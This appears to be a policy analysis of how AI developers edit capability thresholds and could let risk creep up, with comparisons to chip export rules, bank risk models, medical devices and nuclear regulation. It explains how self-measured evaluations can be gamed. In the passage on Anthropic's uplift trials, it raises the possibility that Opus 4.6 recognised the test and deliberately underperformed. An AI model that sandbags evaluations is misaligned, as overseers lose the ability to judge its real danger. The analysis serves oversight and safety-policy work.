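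Ambiguity alone is a weak reason to drop an if-then rule. Under its old policy, Anthropic was already supposed to err on the side of caution when in doubt, and it did so with Claude Opus 4 at a reasonable cost. The real obstacle is that caution at higher levels may require safeguards that are unaffordable or impossible. A company in that position also has a strong incentive to judge that its model has not reached the threshold.

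### Should a threshold be frozen?

A company that never edited its thresholds would be stuck with some it thought were wrong. In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a reason for stronger safeguards. A year later it decided that the levels it had set did not warrant those safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further testing. It also dropped a requirement to run evaluations every three months, because this had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing. Leaving a policy unchanged can even make better testing look like a breach. When staff replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy with better ones, Anthropic listed this among its possible failures to comply, since the policy could be read as requiring them to edit its text first.

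A company that can edit its thresholds can move them when a model gets close to them. Anthropic presumably had most of its test results for Opus 4.8 when it adopted the new CB-2 wording two days before publishing the card. There is no evidence that the results influenced the wording, and the comparison with Mythos Preview suggests that Anthropic didn't need a higher threshold to clear the model. But an outsider can't be sure, and the same timing would look much worse for a model closer to the threshold.

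A developer can also move a threshold by how it interprets the text. Anthropic said in 2025 that if its policy was unintentionally ambiguous, it would follow the judgement of its CEO or its Responsible Scaling Officer and try to clarify the text in the next update. An interpretation adopted to decide one model's case could then become the written rule for later models.

### Applying the old and new wording together

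A developer that edits a threshold could judge its next model under both wordings and publish both verdicts. If the model meets both or neither, the edit made no difference to that release. If it meets only the new wording, the developer adds the safeguards the new policy requires. If it meets only the old one, the developer should either apply the old safeguards to that release or explain publicly why it no longer thinks they are necessary. Mowshowitz similarly hoped that Anthropic would say so if Opus 4.8 crossed the old threshold but not the new one, even if Anthropic considered this acceptable, though he did not think it had happened.

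This would have taken little extra work for Opus 4.8, because Anthropic had already published the old and new threshold texts and had judged Mythos Preview under the old one. Anthropic would mainly have needed to add a paragraph on whether speeding up expert teams counted as significant help.

The case for judging a new model under both the old and new policies is even stronger when a developer removes a threshold altogether. After Anthropic removed AI R&D-4, its policy no longer required it to say whether a new model could do a junior researcher's job, even though the company had just said that this was getting harder to rule out. Applying both policies to the next release would have given readers that answer.

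Comparing each version of a threshold only with the previous one has the same weakness as comparing models that way. A developer could change the threshold a little with every edit, and no two consecutive wordings would differ much. Keeping the earliest wording as a permanent reference would reveal the total change. But judging a model under both wordings does not prevent biased judgement, since an assessor who wants a low result can find one under either.

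A developer could also freeze the wording when it starts testing a model, so that any edit applies only to later models. A notice period would have a similar effect. In 2025 Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect, but since February 2026 it has promised only to publish them on or before the effective date, which allows for no notice. Waiting has a drawback if the edit makes a threshold stricter, so stricter changes could apply at once and looser ones after a delay. An edit that makes some parts stricter and others looser, like the one in May 2026, would have to wait unless the developer could split it.

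Readers also need to know what each edit does. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for several versions of its policy, including 3.3, but lists none for 3.0, its most extensive rewrite. A developer could label every change as raising the bar, lowering it or clarifying it, and ask an outside body to check the labels. One candidate is METR, the evaluation group that reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic's board must already approve policy changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company, but the policy does not give the trust a veto.

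When a threshold depends on judgement, the developer can decide in advance what evidence would change its mind. For AI R&D-4, Anthropic could have listed the tasks in a junior researcher's job, chosen who would judge the model's work on each, and said how many failures would mean the model had not reached the threshold.

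## What happened with multi-part and self-measured limits in other industries?

AI companies have applied capability thresholds only since 2023, too short a time to show how well such limits work over time. Regulators in other industries have longer experience with limits that combine several measurements, rely on companies' own measurements, or compare each product with an earlier one. In the three cases below, companies gained more freedom than the regulator intended, mostly without breaking a rule.

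### The chip export rule of 2022

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chips used to train AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set two conditions, and a chip had to meet both:

- The chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more (its interconnect speed).
- It had a performance score of 4,800 or more. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

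The Bureau drafted the performance condition carefully. It added up the scores of all the processing units on a chip, so a manufacturer gained nothing by dividing the work among them. It used the theoretical maximum, with every unit running at once, and the highest figure the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. But the two conditions formed an "all" rule, so a chip with a slow interconnect was not covered, however high its performance score.

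Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and later the H800. These were versions of its A100 and H100 with the interconnect speed cut to 400 gigabytes per second but nearly the same performance on AI work. Nvidia said openly that the A800 met the government's test. The last row of the table shows a later chip, the H20.

| Chip | Performance score | Interconnect (GB/s) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
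|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | restricted | restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | not restricted | restricted |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | restricted | restricted |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | not restricted | restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | not restricted | not restricted |

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) reported that some chips the rule did not cover could train AI models almost as well as those it did. The Bureau dropped the interconnect condition and placed a chip in the most restricted group if it scored 4,800 or more, or if it scored at least 1,600 with a *performance density* of at least 5.92. Performance density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

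The Bureau added a density limit to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match the power of a restricted one. Three chips that each score 1,600 together match one that scores 4,800. Under the new rule, a chip with a score of 1,600 has to be larger than 270 square millimetres to stay out of the top group, and one just under 4,800 has to be larger than about 810, which is close to the largest chip that standard equipment can print in one piece. A manufacturer can still avoid the limit, but only by using more silicon. The Bureau also created a second group for weaker chips, which exporters could send to China if they gave notice and the government did not object within 25 days.

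Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. One branch of the second group began at a score of 2,400, and the other required a density of at least 3.2. The H20 scored 2,368 and had a density of about 2.9, so it met neither condition. It also had faster memory than the H100, an advantage in running a finished model that the rule did not count. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or interconnect speed. US policy on these chips has changed several times since.

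Replacing "and" with "or" stopped one easy way around the limit, but the H20 provided another because it was strong on a measure that the rule left out. A weapons threshold that lists design, testing and production has the same weakness if a model mostly helps with planning.

The comparison with AI is weaker on measurement. Nvidia actually slowed the A800's interconnect, and any buyer could check. Manufacturers also want to advertise high speeds, so a rule that relies on advertised speeds is fairly safe. But an AI developer can lower a component score without changing the model, for example by allowing fewer attempts, and it has no commercial reason to advertise that its model can help with weapons.

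One part of the 2023 rule exempts chips that score below 4,800 if they are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters", so a company's own description of a chip can affect whether the chip needs a licence.

The Bureau also restricted exports for use in Chinese supercomputers, which it defined by total computing capacity within a given volume. Because the limit applies to the total, a buyer cannot avoid it by using weaker chips. But one commenter pointed out that an operator could start below the limit and upgrade later with parts from other suppliers. The Bureau answered that it would continue to name known supercomputer operators, and that exporters need only evaluate the information they receive in the normal course of business. No single supplier sees the operator's total capacity, just as no single AI developer would see all of a weapons program's AI use if the program used models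 from several developers.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses if borrowers don't repay. Capital is expensive, so banks usually prefer to hold less of it. Under Basel II, an international agreement that took effect in 2007, a bank could use its own models to estimate each borrower's chance of default. A lower estimate reduced the amount of capital the bank needed.

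*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested those estimates with loan records from Germany's central bank. Of the 1,603 German banks in the sample, 45 adopted the new approach, and they made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, over several years. During that period, a bank's estimates for some loans determined how much capital it had to hold, while its estimates for other loans did not.

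Behn and colleagues could therefore compare two of these banks' estimates for the same firm in the same year, when only one of the loans was in an approved portfolio. Both banks were estimating the chance that the firm would default within a year, so their estimates should have been about the same. But the estimates that affected capital were 22–29% lower than those that did not, which reduced the capital implied for such loans by 12.5–17.5%. Behn and colleagues calculated that if regulators had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the loans under the new approach, an increase of 76%.

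The banks charged similar or higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the risk. They also underestimated it most where they had most to gain. The underestimate was largest for apparently safe borrowers, because a small cut in a low estimate saves a lot of capital. Banks that were short of capital also made lower estimates.

None of this required fraud, and Behn and colleagues say their paper is not about explicit manipulation. Banks did not significantly lower their estimates when an existing loan moved to the new approach, but the error was larger for loans made after the reform than for earlier ones. The researchers compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

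Supervisors had checked the models in advance. A bank had to show that it had used a model internally for three years before approval, and then validate it every year afterward. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and approval did not prevent the bias. Estimates were further off under the version of the rules that let banks estimate more quantities, such as their losses in a default. The effect was weaker for firms with a credit rating from an outside agency, perhaps because supervisors could compare the bank's estimate with the rating, but such firms made up only 0.1% of the sample.

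AI developers have similar discretion over component scores, and the German study suggests that many defensible choices can add up to a bias even if nobody falsifies a result. It also suggests looking for bias in scores close to a threshold and at companies for which a delay would be especially costly.

### Trading losses as a check

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) studies a different estimate, the daily loss that banks trading in financial markets expect to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Banks report this figure to regulators, who use it to set how much capital each bank must hold. Regulators then count the days, called exceptions, when the bank's losses exceed the figure.

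With 63 trading days in a quarter, a bank with accurate estimates should average 0.63 exceptions. Begley and colleagues collected 497 quarterly observations from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013, and found an average of 0.54, slightly below the expected rate. The average was 0.09 before the financial crisis, 1.52 during 2007–2009 and 0.15 afterwards, which means the estimates understated risk during the crisis, when regulators most needed them.

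Market turmoil explains some of this, so the researchers compared banks within the same quarter and allowed for lasting differences between them. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, an increase of about twice the sample average number of exceptions. A bank with little capital benefits more from reporting low risk today, while the penalty comes later, if at all.

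To test whether weak banks were underreporting risk or simply had worse models, Begley and colleagues used a step in the penalties. A bank with up to four exceptions in the past year is in the "green" zone, and a fifth moves it into the "yellow" zone, which brings closer scrutiny and usually a higher capital charge. Banks just below the line have a strong reason to avoid another exception. Banks just above it already face much of the penalty, so they lose less by underreporting again. Modelling skill is unlikely to change sharply at that line, yet banks just above it had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as those just below.

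Both studies rely on regular outcome data, which AI developers lack. Some borrowers default every year and trading desks make losses every month, so researchers can compare an estimate with what happened. A missed weapons capability may become apparent only when somebody uses the model to do harm, and even then investigators may be unable to tell how much the model contributed.

Evaluators could partly check developers' rule-outs by retesting old models with newer methods. If a model scores far higher than its developer originally reported, the first test understated its ability. But a retest can't show how much the model would help a real program, and it may miss abilities that the newer methods also fail to draw out. As with the quiet years in the trading data, a long period without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that a developer's rule-outs were correct if few capable groups had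 tried to cause one.

### The Basel floor

Basel III, the later agreement, keeps internal models but limits how much banks can save by using them. The euro area's central bank, the ECB (2023), describes three changes:

- Banks can no longer use their own models for certain types of loan.
- Where they still can, some of the numbers they put into the models have minimum values.
- The *output floor* limits the final result. A bank's total risk-weighted assets (its assets scaled by risk, which determine its capital requirement) cannot fall below 72.5% of the total under a standard method that uses the regulator's own formulas.

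Suppose the standard method gives a bank a total of €100 billion and its own models give €60 billion. The bank must then use the floor of €72.5 billion. But if the models give €80 billion and the right answer is €95 billion, the floor has no effect. The floor limits the size of the error but doesn't remove the bias. According to *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks*, Basel Committee figures suggested that the floor would constrain about a quarter of banks by 2028, compared with 6% at the end of 2021.

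The floor has drawbacks because a standard method is crude. A bank with unusually safe borrowers may have to hold more capital than its risk warrants, which gives it less reason to measure risk well. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, nevertheless argues that the case for weakening the EU's floor is flimsy, because the extra capital is small across the sector and there is no evidence that capital requirements have constrained lending in the euro area.

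In March 2026, US regulators took a different approach and proposed ending the use of internal models for credit and operational risk. Banks could still use models for market risk, and Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* reports that the proposal rejects an output floor there. The kind of estimate that Begley and colleagues found unreliable would therefore have no output floor, though regulators could still penalise exceptions.

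An AI regulator could copy the floor by running a standard set of tests and limiting how far a developer's own assessment could fall below the result. In the invented case where five stages are each scored out of 10 and the threshold is a total of 20, suppose the standard tests give 30 and the developer argues for 16. A floor of 72.5% would hold the score at 21.75, so the model would reach the threshold. But if the standard tests gave 24, the floor would be 17.4, and the developer could still argue that the model was below the threshold. Bank capital varies continuously, so a partial correction always helps, but a partial correction to an AI score matters only if it lifts the score to the threshold. A 72.5% floor would guarantee that only for models with a standard score of about 27.6 or more.

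Finding the standard method is the harder problem. Bank regulators can assign a fixed weight to a class of loans and accept that it will be wrong for many of them. But a fixed set of AI tests becomes less informative as models improve, and developers may train for it. An AI regulator would have to keep replacing the tests while keeping scores comparable over time.

### Medical devices cleared by comparison

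Manufacturers of most medical devices that need review before sale in the United States do not have to prove in a clinical trial that the devices are safe. Under the 510(k) process, which dates from 1976, a manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the *predicate*. The two must have the same intended use, and any new technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. A device cleared this way can then serve as a predicate for later ones. The first predicates were devices already on the market in 1976, which had never gone through the process.

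The DePuy ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball in a metal socket, shows how long the resulting chains can be. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its chain back through 95 devices and more than five decades of design changes to metal hips that surgeons had stopped using. The FDA cleared the ASR XL without a clinical trial. DePuy withdrew its ASR hips in 2010, after a British registry showed that about one patient in eight had needed another operation within five years.

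Small increases in failure rate can add up undetected along such a chain. Suppose 4% of the first implants fail within five years, and each new design raises the failure rate by a tenth. The second design fails in 4.4% of patients. A trial would need about 39,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, so no manufacturer would run one, and the two devices would look equivalent. After twelve such steps the failure rate is 12.6%. A trial comparing the last device directly with the first would need only about 160 patients in each group, but the process never requires that comparison.

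In 2011 an Institute of Medicine committee, which the FDA had asked to review the 510(k) process, concluded that comparing a device with a predicate could not establish that the device was safe when nobody had established that the predicate was. The committee recommended replacing 510(k) with a system that assessed safety and effectiveness directly and followed devices after sale. It did not claim that the devices already cleared were unsafe. The FDA kept 510(k), which handles thousands of devices a year, many of them minor improvements on familiar products.

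In 2018 the FDA proposed steering manufacturers towards newer predicates, because nearly a fifth of clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old. This can stop a company from matching an outdated standard, but it does not prevent drift, since the newest device may be at the end of a long chain of predicates. For some well-understood types of device, manufacturers can now also show that a product meets performance criteria set by the FDA, without comparing it directly with a predicate. Those criteria do not change when a slightly worse device comes onto the market.

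AI developers do the same thing when they clear a model because it is no more capable overall than the last one. The EU's Code of Practice mostly avoids this by requiring a full assessment of the reference model. The FDA uses fixed criteria only for devices whose failures it already understands, and such criteria are harder to write for AI because its failures are less well understood.

Like loan defaults, faulty hip implants show up within a few years, because surgeons report replacement operations to a registry. AI developers have no comparable count of failures.

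## Can tracking cumulative change catch gradual increases?

In the hip-implant example, a direct comparison of the last design with the first would have exposed the drift. Cumulative tracking makes that kind of comparison routine. A developer measures total change since a fixed starting point, as well as change since the last release. It can do this in three ways:

- *Retesting against a fixed baseline.* The developer compares every new model with the same starting point, such as the technology of 2023 or one old model that it keeps for the purpose.
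- *Keeping a running total.* The developer compares each release with the one before and adds up the gains.
- *Reporting periodically on all its models.* Every few months, the developer assesses the risk from everything it has on the market, whether or not it has just released something.

Retesting against the old baseline gives the clearest answer, but only while that baseline still exists. A running total requires only the previous model for each comparison, but the errors from every comparison add up. A periodic report can cover what several models do together, but the assessors have to judge the total themselves.

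### The cumulative-sum test

Factories have long used running totals to notice when a machine slowly drifts out of adjustment. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, a manual for statistical software, recommends the cumulative-sum test for small shifts and gradual drift. After each measurement, the tester updates a sum S:

S = the larger of 0 and (previous S + x − k)

Here x is the new increment and k is an allowance for changes too small to matter. S starts at zero, and the alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h.

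The developer can add logarithms, as with the sum-of-fractions rule, so x is the natural logarithm of the new model's uplift over the previous one. In the earlier series of 1.3-times releases, x is always 0.262. Suppose the developer sets k at 0.05, to discount a gain of about 5% per release, and h at 0.8.

| Release | S | Total uplift since the start | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.21 | 1.3 | no |
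| Second | 0.42 | 1.7 | no |
| Third | 0.64 | 2.2 | no |
| Fourth | 0.85 | 2.9 | yes |

The cumulative alarm goes off at the fourth release, when the program is 2.9 times as likely to succeed as it was at the start. No single release triggers the per-release limit of 1.5.

The floor at zero keeps a run of poor results from offsetting later gains, but a developer could still game the total. If it released a cheap model half as useful as its flagship and entered it in the series, S would fall by about 0.7, losing most of its value. The series should therefore include only models that improve on the developer's best.

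Because of the allowance, a developer whose releases each add 5% never sets off the alarm, even though twenty of them multiply the program's chance by 2.7. A developer can also exploit the allowance by splitting larger releases. Dividing each 1.3-fold increase into five equal steps would raise S by only about 0.0025 per release, and the alarm would come after more than 300 releases. Granting the allowance per quarter instead of per release removes the reward for splitting. Growth slower than the allowance would still go undetected, so the developer also needs a limit on total growth since the start. That limit matters after an alarm too, because resetting S to zero would let growth resume from a higher level.

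Like the product rule, this test can miss help to a strong program. A rise in the chance of success from 33% to 66% adds only 0.69 to the sum, which is below the limit even without an allowance. The developer could instead track the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In this case the odds roughly quadruple, which would add about 1.39, the logarithm of 4.

### Late alarms and false alarms

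SAS, another maker of statistical software, describes choosing h and k by the *average run length*, the average number of measurements before an alarm. This average should be high when nothing has changed and low after a real change. Lowering h shortens it in both cases.

The severity of this trade-off depends on how precisely the developer can measure uplift. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the interval for a typical task implies a standard error of about 0.32 on the logarithmic scale. The next table keeps k at 0.05 and assumes independent errors of that size in every comparison. Its last column uses a standard approximation to estimate how often the alarm would sound if the models never improved.

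| Limit h | Alarm in the 1.3 series, without error | Total uplift by then | Average releases per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | second release | 1.7 | 7 or 8 |
| 0.8 | fourth release | 2.9 | about 20 |
| 1.6 | eighth release | 8.2 | about 79 |

Factories can use stricter settings. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, uses a k of half a standard deviation and an h of five, which gives about one false alarm, upward or downward, per 465 samples. With an error of 0.32, the same settings would delay the alarm in the 1.3 series until the sixteenth release, but the program would already have a 95% chance of success after the thirteenth.

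A false alarm every twenty releases seems tolerable if the alarm only triggers a full assessment. At six releases a year, that means one unnecessary assessment every three years or so. If the alarm automatically required expensive safeguards, the developer would probably want a higher limit, which would allow more growth before the alarm sounded.

Starting S above zero can also speed up the first alarm. JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts* reports that this head start has little effect when the process is stable. If S started at 0.4 in the example, the alarm would come at the second release. A head start would suit a developer that begins tracking late and doesn't know how much uplift it has already added.

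### How errors build up

Random errors partly cancel when a developer adds up comparisons, but their combined size grows with the square root of the number of comparisons. After six releases, an error of 0.32 per comparison becomes 0.79. The estimated total of 4.8 then has a 95% interval from about 1.0 to 23, so the developer could barely rule out that its models had added nothing. One direct comparison of the sixth model with the starting point, at the same precision, would give an interval from 2.6 to 9.1.

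The developer can avoid most of this build-up of error by scoring every model once on a common scale and reusing the score. If it scores the third model too high, the step up to that model looks too large and the next step looks too small by the same amount, so the error cancels out in the total. Errors don't cancel this way if the developer runs a new trial with different participants for each pair of models.

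Bias is worse because it doesn't cancel out. Suppose the developer underestimates every step by a tenth, recording 1.17 instead of 1.3. The alarm then comes at the eighth release, when the true uplift is 8.2 times, instead of at the fourth. People could easily disagree by a tenth over a single component score, so the running total is reliable only if the component scores are protected against gaming.

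### Nuclear material accounting

Nuclear inspectors face the same problem, because someone could remove material from a plant a little at a time. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's objective as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities". The limit therefore applies to the total removed, so a plant can't satisfy it by keeping each removal small. Inspectors distinguish abrupt diversion, in which a large amount goes missing at once, from protracted diversion, in which small removals add up.

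At regular intervals, the plant's operator measures its stock and calculates the *material unaccounted for*:

starting stock + inputs − outputs − final stock

With perfect measurement and no losses, the result is zero. Suppose the monthly figure has a standard error of 3 units and somebody takes 2 units a month. That loss is too small to stand out in any one month. After a year, though, 24 units are missing, while the standard error of the yearly total is only about 10 if the monthly errors are independent. The shortfall is then 2.3 standard errors, enough to justify an investigation. Real plants do somewhat better because one month's final stock is the next month's starting stock, so an error in counting it cancels in the yearly total.

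The method is weaker at large plants. If the plant were ten times as big, with the same percentage error, the yearly error would be about 100 units, and the missing 24 would be too small to distinguish from it. Partly for this reason, critics have long doubted that the IAEA can meet its objective at plants that process material in bulk. A scale that always reads slightly high or low also produces a steady discrepancy that looks like theft or hides it. Inspectors therefore use seals and cameras as well.

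Nuclear inspectors have two advantages over AI assessors. They measure material in a fixed unit, the kilogram, and a plant's balance should be zero if nothing is missing. AI developers expect their models to improve, so detecting a change proves little. The assessor has to estimate how large the change is and how much of it would help a weapons program.

### Small changes at nuclear power plants

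US rules for nuclear power plants are a closer match because they permit small increases in risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets a plant's owner propose changes to its approved design or operation, such as testing certain valves less often. Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), explains how the NRC judges the added risk. The main measure is the estimated frequency of damage to the reactor core.

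| Increase from the change, per reactor per year | NRC's approach |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it, usually without requiring the plant's total risk |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

A second scale, ten times stricter, covers accidents that release a lot of radioactive material early.

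Suppose a plant's total is 5 in 100,000 and its owner proposes a series of changes that each add 0.9 in 100,000. After five changes the total is 9.5 in 100,000. The sixth would take it over 1 in 10,000, so the NRC would normally refuse it. This part of the guide prevents creep by limiting both the size of each step and the total.

The guide is weakest on the smallest changes. An owner could make 55 changes of 0.9 in 1,000,000 before the same plant came close to the limit, and the guide doesn't require the owner to calculate the total for any of them unless something suggests that the total is too high. NRC instead asks decision-makers to "track and consider the cumulative effect" of changes, and it expects the plant's risk model to include earlier ones. An owner whose figures approach a limit should also report the combined effect of past changes and the trend. Owners can submit related changes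 together, but they should not use a lower risk from rare events, such as earthquakes, to offset a higher risk from fairly common ones, such as a ruptured steam-generator tube.

The NRC also treats its numbers as approximate. It calls the lines between categories intentionally blurry and reviews an application more closely as its figures approach a line. A sharp line would give applicants an incentive to land just below it, as the banks did with their fifth exception.

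This depends on a detailed model of each plant, built from data on how often pumps, valves and generators fail. The model's results share one unit, so engineers can add them. AI developers have no equivalent model of a weapons program. They could still adopt the guide's structure, with a modest allowance for each release and a limit on the total, even if they had to use rough uplift estimates at first.

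### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Among AI companies' policies, Anthropic's comes close to the periodic design. It requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and the reports don't have to coincide with a release. When Anthropic introduced them in February 2026, it said they would "quantify risk across all our deployed models".

Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic's report must cover every model publicly available on a *coverage date*, which can be up to 30 days before publication. For each threat, Anthropic must analyse the risk that remains after safeguards and discuss whether that risk has crossed the relevant threshold. It must also say so if it considers a model's risk significant in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. A careful report that uses the policy's suggested 2023 baseline should show growth that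 a comparison with last quarter's model would miss.

A model released just after the coverage date could go about seven months before a Risk Report covers it. If a new model came out every two months and each multiplied uplift by 1.3, uplift would more than double in that time.

Anthropic must publish an off-cycle analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. An analysis in a system card counts as public analysis, so each card raises the baseline for comparison. A series of modest improvements, each with its own card, may therefore never trigger the rule. This matters less because readers would still get the system cards, and the next Risk Report would cover all the models still on the market.

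The scope is narrower for models that Anthropic uses only internally. A report has to include them if they pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. An internal model that was unusually good at weapons work but didn't pose those greater risks could be left out, even though anyone who stole it would get all its abilities. Anthropic must separately analyse some internal models within 30 days of finding that they pose such increased risks, but weapons ability alone doesn't trigger this rule either.

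The policy's main gap is that it doesn't require a running total. Anthropic must publish each covered model's test results, subject to redactions, and an overall risk assessment. It doesn't have to repeat earlier tests, show how each component score has changed since 2023, or explain how it combined the scores. If every report included a table of those scores, with the old and new tests marked, readers could calculate the total themselves.

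### "Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds"

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) handles rapid releases more directly. It looks for minimum thresholds that outsiders could check at every company. For automated AI research, the proposed limit is reached when AI progress is at least five times faster than its earlier trend for at least three months. The paper argues that this limit is compatible with the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

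They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of general ability into one score. For a company's newest leading model, they calculate:

rate of improvement = (new score − score m releases ago) ÷ years between the two releases

A company crosses the threshold if its rate of change between two releases is at least five times the trend and the releases are at least three months apart. The comparison has to look back several releases because a company that released a model every two months would never have a three-month gap between consecutive releases. The trend comes from a fixed period, such as 2024, because steady acceleration would also raise a trend that kept updating, and the ratio might never reach five.

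Anterola and colleagues apply the formula to Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 in April 2026. The previous leading model, Opus 4.6, was only 61 days old, so they compare Mythos with Opus 4.5, whose score 134 days earlier was 145. Between those two models, scores rose at a rate of 43.6 points a year, which is 2.66 times the earlier trend of 16.4 and well below the limit of 5 times.

The formula catches a burst of progress that a company has divided among several releases, but it doesn't limit total progress, so a company improving at four times the trend could continue indefinitely without crossing the threshold. That may be acceptable for a threshold about acceleration, but a threshold for weapons capabilities also has to catch steady growth.

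A company can also lower its measured rate of improvement by delaying a release. If Mythos had scored 176, it would have improved at 5.2 times the trend and crossed the limit. Holding the same model back for another thirty days would have reduced the rate to 4.2 times the trend. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They would prefer to use the date when a model becomes available inside the company, and suggest that outside auditors may be needed to establish it.

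Researchers have described a rule for biological weapons but conclude that nobody can apply it yet. Experts would estimate the model's uplift at each stage relative to a world without generative AI, giving a range for each estimate, and a simulation would combine the estimates. The rule would trigger if total uplift exceeded a preset ratio, for example 2, at the 90th percentile of the simulated results, and if the uplift was concentrated at the physical and hands-on stages that now hold programs back. This is a product rule with a fixed baseline, so in principle it would catch creep across both stages and releases, but the estimates for each stage don't exist.

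The paper also contains a hint that creep may have happened. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic conceded in April 2026 that, on a very literal reading of its threshold for novel weapons, Claude Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help. Anthropic thought that reading poorly matched the danger it had in mind, and reworded the threshold the next month. But if the literal reading was right, an earlier model had already met the original threshold without Anthropic announcing it at the time.

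### Tests and baselines that wear out

A running total stops working when its tests saturate. If a model's score rises from 96% to 99%, the ratio of 1.03 is within the allowance, however much the model's real ability has grown. Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that was unsaturated, validated across the field and relevant to the whole chain of work. They consider Anthropic's trials with human participants the closest to meeting these criteria, but other companies don't run the same trials and outsiders can't repeat them.

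Those trials show why a fixed baseline is useful. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without a model, and with Opus 4.5 the ratio rose to 1.97. Few rules would flag an increase of about 8% between models, yet it brought the ratio just short of the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The groups were small and no confidence intervals were published, so all of these differences could be noise. Opus 4.6 might also have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

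Developers can replace a saturated test and still track change over time if they run the old and new tests on the same models for a while and link the scores. The Epoch index uses overlapping tests to compare models from different years. Each link adds some error, and the results depend on which tests are included. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index from a different set of tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

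A developer can more easily use a retired model as a baseline if it keeps the weights, but it should also keep the software and settings that people used with the model at the time. A 2023 model with 2026 tools may do much better than anything available in 2023, and using it as the baseline would make the uplift from every later model look smaller. Retiring a model also doesn't undo the help it gave, because a weapons program keeps the designs and plans it has already made.

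The pre-AI baseline is the hardest to recreate. For cyberattacks, researchers can start from records of breaches and losses. Anterola and colleagues point out that for advanced biological attacks, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm are all unobserved, so they can't check their estimates against outcomes. A well-documented control group could become a reference for later trials. The practical choice is probably to freeze an imperfect baseline now, measure later changes against it, and estimate the uplift that came before.

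### Totals across developers

Even perfect tracking by each company would miss help that a program gets from several companies' models combined. In the earlier example, where A's model helped with planning and design and B's with testing and production, each company's cumulative sum would be 0.62, below the limit of 0.8. The program that uses both models is 3.8 times as likely to succeed as it was without them, so a combined sum would be about 1.3.

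Nobody publicly tracks that combined total. If Anthropic considers the industry's absolute risk high and justifies going ahead partly by its own small contribution, it must compare its models' capabilities and safeguards with competitors'. If that argument plays a major role, its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. These rules require the company to explain its reasoning, but not to measure what the models can do in combination. It also has limited access to other companies' results.

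A regulator or government testing institute could keep a rough total without testing every combination of models (ten models alone make 45 pairs). It could give all the models the same tests, take the highest score on each dimension, and multiply those scores. For A and B, this gives the correct figure of 3.8. The result would be too high for a program that couldn't access every model, and too low if two models working on the same stage did better than either alone. Companies would also need to use common tests and share results they now keep confidential.

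## How large should a safety margin be?

A developer that tracks total uplift still has to choose the level at which it will act. If it waits until a test shows the level it considers dangerous, it will probably act too late, because the test may understate the model's ability and the next model will be better. It therefore has to set the trigger lower, and the gap between the two levels is the *safety margin*. Raman and colleagues recommend margins that are "adequate" for the uncertainties in estimating and reducing risk. That doesn't specify a size, but a developer can work one out from the margin's parts.

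### Calculating the margin

A model can be more dangerous than its test result suggests for three reasons, and the developer can express each as a factor:

- Uplift will grow before the next assessment, say by a factor of 1.3.
- Weak elicitation hides some of the model's ability, so true uplift may be 1.5 times what the testers could draw out.
- Random measurement error may have lowered the result, by a factor of up to 1.4.

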